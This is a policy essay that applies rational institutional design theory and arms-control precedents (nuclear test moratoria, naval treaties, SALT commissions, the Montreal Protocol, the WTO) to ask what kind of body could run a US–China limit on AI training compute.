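Countries that host data centres can vote on the limit only if there is a body for them to vote in. The United States and China might instead manage the limit through their own ministries and intelligence services, or set up a two-member commission. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) tries to explain why governments choose one arrangement over another. It assumes that states design institutions deliberately, so the design should depend on the problem the states want to solve.

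### Whether the task needs a body at all

An institution here means any explicit arrangement that governments negotiate to require, forbid or permit something. A treaty counts even if it has no staff. Governments first ask whether they need an institution at all, since their own agencies may be able to do the work. If they do need one, they look for an existing institution that could take on the job, and create a new one only if none fits.

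National agencies might be enough to run a cap on new data-centre capacity, because satellites can largely check it. Two presidents could sign the agreement, have their intelligence services monitor compliance, and review it once a year.

A cap on training compute needs a body that can keep making decisions after the presidents have agreed to it. The cap loosens as algorithms improve, because the same amount of compute can then train a more capable model. It also requires on-site inspectors, and it will produce evidence that reasonable people interpret differently.

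### What the theory predicts

Koremenos and colleagues describe a problem mainly by how strongly members are tempted to cheat, how much they disagree over shares, how many members there are, and what they are unsure about. They measure the temptation to cheat by the lowest discount factor at which cooperation can last. In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, that factor was one half.

They also distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. A government may not know what its rival is doing, what the consequences will be, or what the rival wants. All three apply to AI. China cannot see what an American company trains in private, nobody knows how dangerous the next model will be, and neither China nor the United States is sure whether the other wants safety or dominance.

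Each of the article's 16 conjectures predicts how one feature of an institution changes as one of these problems gets worse. The table applies the most relevant ones.

| Feature | What the conjectures predict | Applied to a two-power limit on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Smaller if members are tempted to cheat or doubt each other's aims, larger if they disagree over shares | Begin with two, and make joining costly |
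| Scope | Wider if cheating or shares are a problem | Bargain over chips and model access along with the limit |
| Centralization | Greater if cheating is tempting, or if behaviour or consequences are uncertain | Collect declarations and test results in one place |
| Control | More for each member if there are few of them or consequences are uncertain | Give each side a veto |
| Flexibility | Greater if consequences are uncertain or shares are in dispute, less if there are many members | Make the limit easy to change |

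Joining should require a significant concession, because a government that planned to cheat would be less willing to make one. That concession could be handing over a register of chips.

An agreement can be partly centralized without creating a world authority. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel ruled on a dispute and the injured country then retaliated within set limits. Because of the ruling, other countries knew that this was retaliation and not a new breach. A joint finding could serve the same purpose in an AI agreement. Without one, if the United States restarted training after catching China in a violation, other countries would have to guess which of the two had broken the agreement.

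The theory leaves out what may be the hardest case for AI. Koremenos and colleagues assume that future gains are valuable enough to support cooperation, and they set aside crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm everything else. If one breakout would settle the contest for good, no choice of membership or voting rules would save the agreement. The case studies published with the article cover subjects such as trade, aviation and prisoners of war, but none deals with an arms race.

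### Where the predictions conflict

A small membership is better when the main problem is the temptation to cheat, but disputes over how to divide the gains are easier to settle with more members, because a state worries less about one partner's gains when it has several partners. Koremenos and colleagues suggest keeping the membership small and covering more issues, so that a state that loses on one issue gains on another. But a failure on one issue can then end cooperation on the others. If a training limit had been tied to chip sales in November 2026, the new American chip curbs might have ended both.

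The veto is a bigger difficulty. Because the consequences are uncertain, the two states have reason to make the limit easy to change, but each also has reason to demand a veto, which makes it hard to change. Voting rules cannot help, because a majority of two members is both of them. The important rule is therefore the one for when they disagree.

If a compute cap stays fixed until both governments agree to lower it, either one can loosen the limit by doing nothing, since better algorithms will get more out of the same compute. If the cap instead falls on a schedule until both agree to stop it, either government can keep the limit tight. A falling cap risks holding back useful AI for longer than necessary, and might tempt a frustrated government to leave the agreement. But a fixed cap risks the catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent, so the falling cap seems the better default.

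Trade law has already made this kind of switch. Under GATT, a country that lost a case could block the ruling, because adopting it required everyone's consent. Since 1995, a WTO ruling has stood unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Similarly, a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. In a council of two, both members would have to vote to stop it.

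A powerful state can still get around such a rule. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, leaving it with too few judges to hear cases since 2019. A losing country can therefore stall a ruling by appealing against it.

### Stopping without a treaty

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything. President Eisenhower offered in August to suspend American tests for a year once talks on a ban had begun. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, the Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and then all three stopped. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first.

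The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear tests. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and more than 50 by early November, including the largest ever. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September.

The rivals had needed only about ten weeks to stop, but they started again even faster, and the side that had prepared in secret gained most. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the world would similarly pause training first and negotiate the permanent rules over a long period afterwards. An informal pause is riskier for AI than for nuclear tests, because the whole world could detect a large nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, whereas a developer could resume training without anyone outside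 noticing. A pause could give negotiators more time, but each extra month would also give a cheat more time to prepare.

The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 were even faster. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later.

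Neither promise came with inspections. In 2004 the US State Department was still concerned that Russia had not kept all of its commitments, and nobody could settle the matter. Both sides could tolerate the uncertainty because their armies could do without these weapons. Bush also wanted the Soviet ones secured before the Soviet Union fell apart. Much of this was therefore parallel restraint, in which each side acted for its own reasons. Neither of the leading AI states, by contrast, thinks it can do without frontier AI.

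### Ships in fixed proportions

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the ratio of battleship tonnage between the powers but set up no body to run it. The parties exchanged inventories of their large warships and told each other when they replaced one, as Scher and colleagues note. They kept to the battleship limits fairly well.

They also moved the competition to cruisers. The treaty capped the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies built cruisers up to the permitted size. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this, and the powers agreed to limit the totals only in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

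The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 provided for a conference after eight years to consider new technical developments. That interval was reasonable for ships, which took years to build in shipyards anyone could photograph, but a new training method can spread in weeks. The treaty's battleship ratio pushed navies towards cruisers, and a compute cap would similarly push companies towards better algorithms and longer use of existing models. The body running an AI agreement would have to look for such substitutes every few months and have the authority to propose limits on them.

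### Commissions for two

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission for their 1972 agreements on strategic arms. Delegations met in private, usually twice a year, to discuss suspicions and work out procedures. In 1973 the Americans asked about new Soviet silos that looked like extra missile launchers. The Soviets replied that the silos were for launch control, and further intelligence confirmed this. The Soviets complained about shelters that hid work on American silos from satellites, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

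The commission did much worse with a real breach. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defence did not allow one. The Soviet Union maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989. The commission ended after the United States left the treaty in 2002.

New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had a similar commission, which could work only if both sides attended. Russia called off a meeting in November 2022, shortly before it was due, and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later.

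A private commission can clear up misunderstandings, which would be useful for AI because a training run is easier to misread than a missile silo. But it cannot make a country admit to a deliberate violation. A six-year argument over a radar was tolerable because the radar gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage. In Gan's main example, a country that breaks a pause on AI catches up with the leader within 12 months, so the commission would need deadlines measured in days and an agreed next step for disputes still unresolved by then.

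### A limit that governments can move

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for changing a limit. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of certain ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Based on their reports, governments can tighten the schedule for gases already on the list through an "adjustment", which binds every member about six months after notification without new ratification. In practice governments adopt adjustments by consensus, but as a last resort they can do so by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and developing countries.

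Governments used this procedure in 1990 to turn the halving into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries used it to move their deadline forward to 1996. The Protocol is still in force and the ozone layer is recovering. Its useful feature for AI is that it has a quick procedure for changing numbers and a separate, slow one for changing obligations.

AI lacks several things that made this easier. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned gases, and no country expected to dominate the others by making more of them. Scientists could also detect violations by sampling the air, which wouldn't reveal a secret training run. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Even with air samples, they took about six years to discover the rise.

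All these arrangements were also slow. The table shows how much a fixed compute cap would weaken between decisions if the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every 8.4 months, the central estimate for past progress. A ban on some research would reduce this effect.

| Interval | Where it comes from | Slippage of a fixed compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Emergency changes in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 1.1× |
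| 6 months | Usual gap between the Standing Consultative Commission's meetings | 1.6× |
| 3 years | Review conferences in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 20× |
| 4 years | Longest gap between Montreal Protocol assessments | 52× |
| 8 years | The Washington treaty's review of new technology | about 2,800× |

A body for AI could therefore meet about as often as the old bilateral commissions did, if it could change the cap at each meeting. Those commissions mostly dealt with how to apply fixed limits.

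### Who decides in the drafts

The draft by Scher and colleagues places an Executive Council at the top. At first, only the United States and China sit on the Council, which makes every decision by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body employs the specialists on chip tracking, inspections and research controls. The Council appoints the body's Director-General for a four-year term. Other countries may join the agreement but can only recommend amendments, while the United States and China can change the text for everyone if they both agree.

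The Director-General can change the compute thresholds at once if waiting would be dangerous. None of the historical precedents here is nearly that fast. But the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so one government could restore the old cap by withholding its consent. The agreement could fix this by letting an emergency reduction stand until both governments agreed to end it, but the governments would then fight bitterly over who became Director-General. Since that appointment also needs consensus, either government could leave the post empty.

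The dispute process has a similar weakness. A country accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the Council can order more monitoring, require the accused to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But it must first find that a breach took place, and a finding against the United States or China would need that country's own agreement. The accuser can still act on its own. Except in emergencies, it is expected to begin with measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and, as a last resort, air strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues want this threat in the text because they think clear consequences deter cheating. These steps could build up real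 pressure on a small country. Between the United States and China, the measures short of Protective Actions are weaker, because either country can veto a Security Council resolution and sanctions would also hurt the country that imposed them.

The Technical Body also has to pass everything it learns to both governments, because neither would rely on a filtered account. This helps each government trust the limit, but it would also spread dangerous discoveries. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A considered what would happen if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and somebody found a very efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would then have the method, and either could use it in secret. A joint body might do better to report only that a discovery is dangerous and seal the details at the site under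 joint control.

Plan A leaves each government in charge of its own companies and lets every country check on the rest, with no single world regulator. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo compares this to the alliance against Nazi Germany. Hundreds of American and Chinese officials would be in constant contact, working out details as they arose, instead of signing a big treaty and going home. The comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because the Soviet Union never belonged to the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint American and British military staff, and the Allies were fighting an enemy that had already attacked them.

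The essay *total research transparency would be nice* calls the sharing of all AI research the main way Plan A's regulation gets decided. Once everybody can see a risky method, experts argue about it in public and governments press each other to ban it. That may work well when the evidence is clear, but otherwise the outcome depends on what, in the scenario's words, "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe.

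Plan A still requires joint control over the supply of new chips, as Astral Codex Ten explains, and in its scenario a Consortium of countries decides when to pause AI altogether. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A omits the voting rule because a tie-break that suited Washington would not suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. The essay adds that agreements normally narrow what the parties can bargain about, whereas this one would leave them to use whatever leverage they had. Plan A's team had debated how much structure to include and thought they had struck the right balance. Default rules would avoid part of the problem because they need no tie-breaker, but the two governments would still have to agree on the defaults.

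A third design gives the decision to specialists. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause their development if the risks were unacceptable. The network would be quicker than a council of diplomats. But the institutes belong to governments, and it is hard to imagine an American institute halting a Chinese company's work on its own authority, or the reverse. China also has no obvious candidate for the role. Asia Society counts at least eight Chinese state bodies with a stake in the subject and finds that none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier risks.

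### The jobs, in order

Precedents and drafts suggest a two-member commission with a permanent technical staff and a short list of duties. The last column gives the default for each case where the two governments cannot agree.

| Job | Who does it | Default without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose a limit | Joint staff draft it, and both governments approve it | The limit already in force continues |
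| 2. Receive declarations | National agencies collect them, and a joint registry stores them | A late declaration triggers an inspection |
| 3. Judge findings | Joint staff report the facts, including their disagreements | Both governments get both versions by a deadline |
| 4. Settle disputes | Commissioners from both sides | The requested inspection goes ahead |
| 5. Revise the limit | Joint staff propose, and both governments approve | The compute cap falls on a fixed schedule |
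| 6. Authorize restart | Both governments for a planned restart, either one after a breach | The limit continues until the agreed term ends |

The first, fifth and sixth jobs need a joint decision because they set the terms of the bargain. The first would probably be the hardest in 2026. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, lists who sets the capability thresholds and who inspects sites with military links among the questions that matter most, and argues that verification cannot produce a deal if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. A commission cannot make either side willing to accept the terms, but it can give negotiators a common set of numbers and a draft that neither side wrote, which would make it harder for either government to dismiss the proposal as the rival's.

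Judging findings calls for a joint report, but the two sides' specialists need not agree on whether there was a breach. If they had to, the accused government could tell its specialists to refuse. They might still agree, for example, that 4,000 chips had moved without notice, and each government could draw its own conclusion from that.

Each country has to be able to decide for itself whether to resume training after a breach. In Gan's model, cheating is deterred because the compliant country can resume training when it catches a cheat, and that threat would fail if the cheat could veto it. Eisenhower's 1959 promise suggests a modest safeguard, requiring any country to give public notice and a reason before it resumes. Even a few days' notice would give the commission a chance to correct a false alarm.

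Each country can do most of the daily work itself, licensing its own companies, punishing offenders and running its own tests, so long as the other can check the results. This limits how much authority the two governments have to give up. China already makes developers register and test models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes its rules as the most extensive in the world and says they have not dramatically slowed innovation. Asia Society expects US–China cooperation on AI to take at least one to two years to develop, and to consist of several layers of technical and political channels instead of one arms control treaty. A small commission could be one of those layers.

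### Extending the Governance Organization

Of the four proposed institutions, only the Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, could plausibly do these jobs. It would have inspectors and technical staff, and its members would include countries that make or host chips. Its governing body could add a reciprocal cap to its standards, but the organization would need a new procedure for adjusting the cap and authorizing a restart.

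Wide membership would make both procedures slower. Koremenos and colleagues predict that larger institutions will be less flexible because each renegotiation takes more effort. They report that commodity agreements among about forty countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the seven large economies of the G-7. Each member would also have less control, and neither Washington nor Beijing would let a general assembly decide how fast its companies may develop AI. Both would demand privileges like those of the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Countries that had joined to help write safety standards might well refuse to grant them.

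Ordinary standard-setting would be too slow for the compute cap. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to produce a standard, and a cap that took that long to revise would be about 20 times too loose by the end. The organization could avoid this delay by letting a small committee change the cap, but that committee would in effect be the commission of two.

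The nuclear precedent also favours keeping them apart. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites, but Washington and Moscow never asked it to administer the limits on their own arsenals and used bilateral commissions instead. In 1996 the two governments and the agency began working out how its inspectors could check material removed from American and Russian weapons. They spent six years developing methods but never used them.

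A wider organization would be more useful alongside the commission. It could inspect data centres in Malaysia or the Gulf, apply the two powers' limit to other countries' companies, and pass the results to the joint registry. Its members would want something in return for enforcing a limit they had not chosen, and bargaining over that could take years. The International Atomic Energy Agency came into being more than three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it. The commission needs only two governments to agree, so it could start work while members were still negotiating the wider organization's charter.
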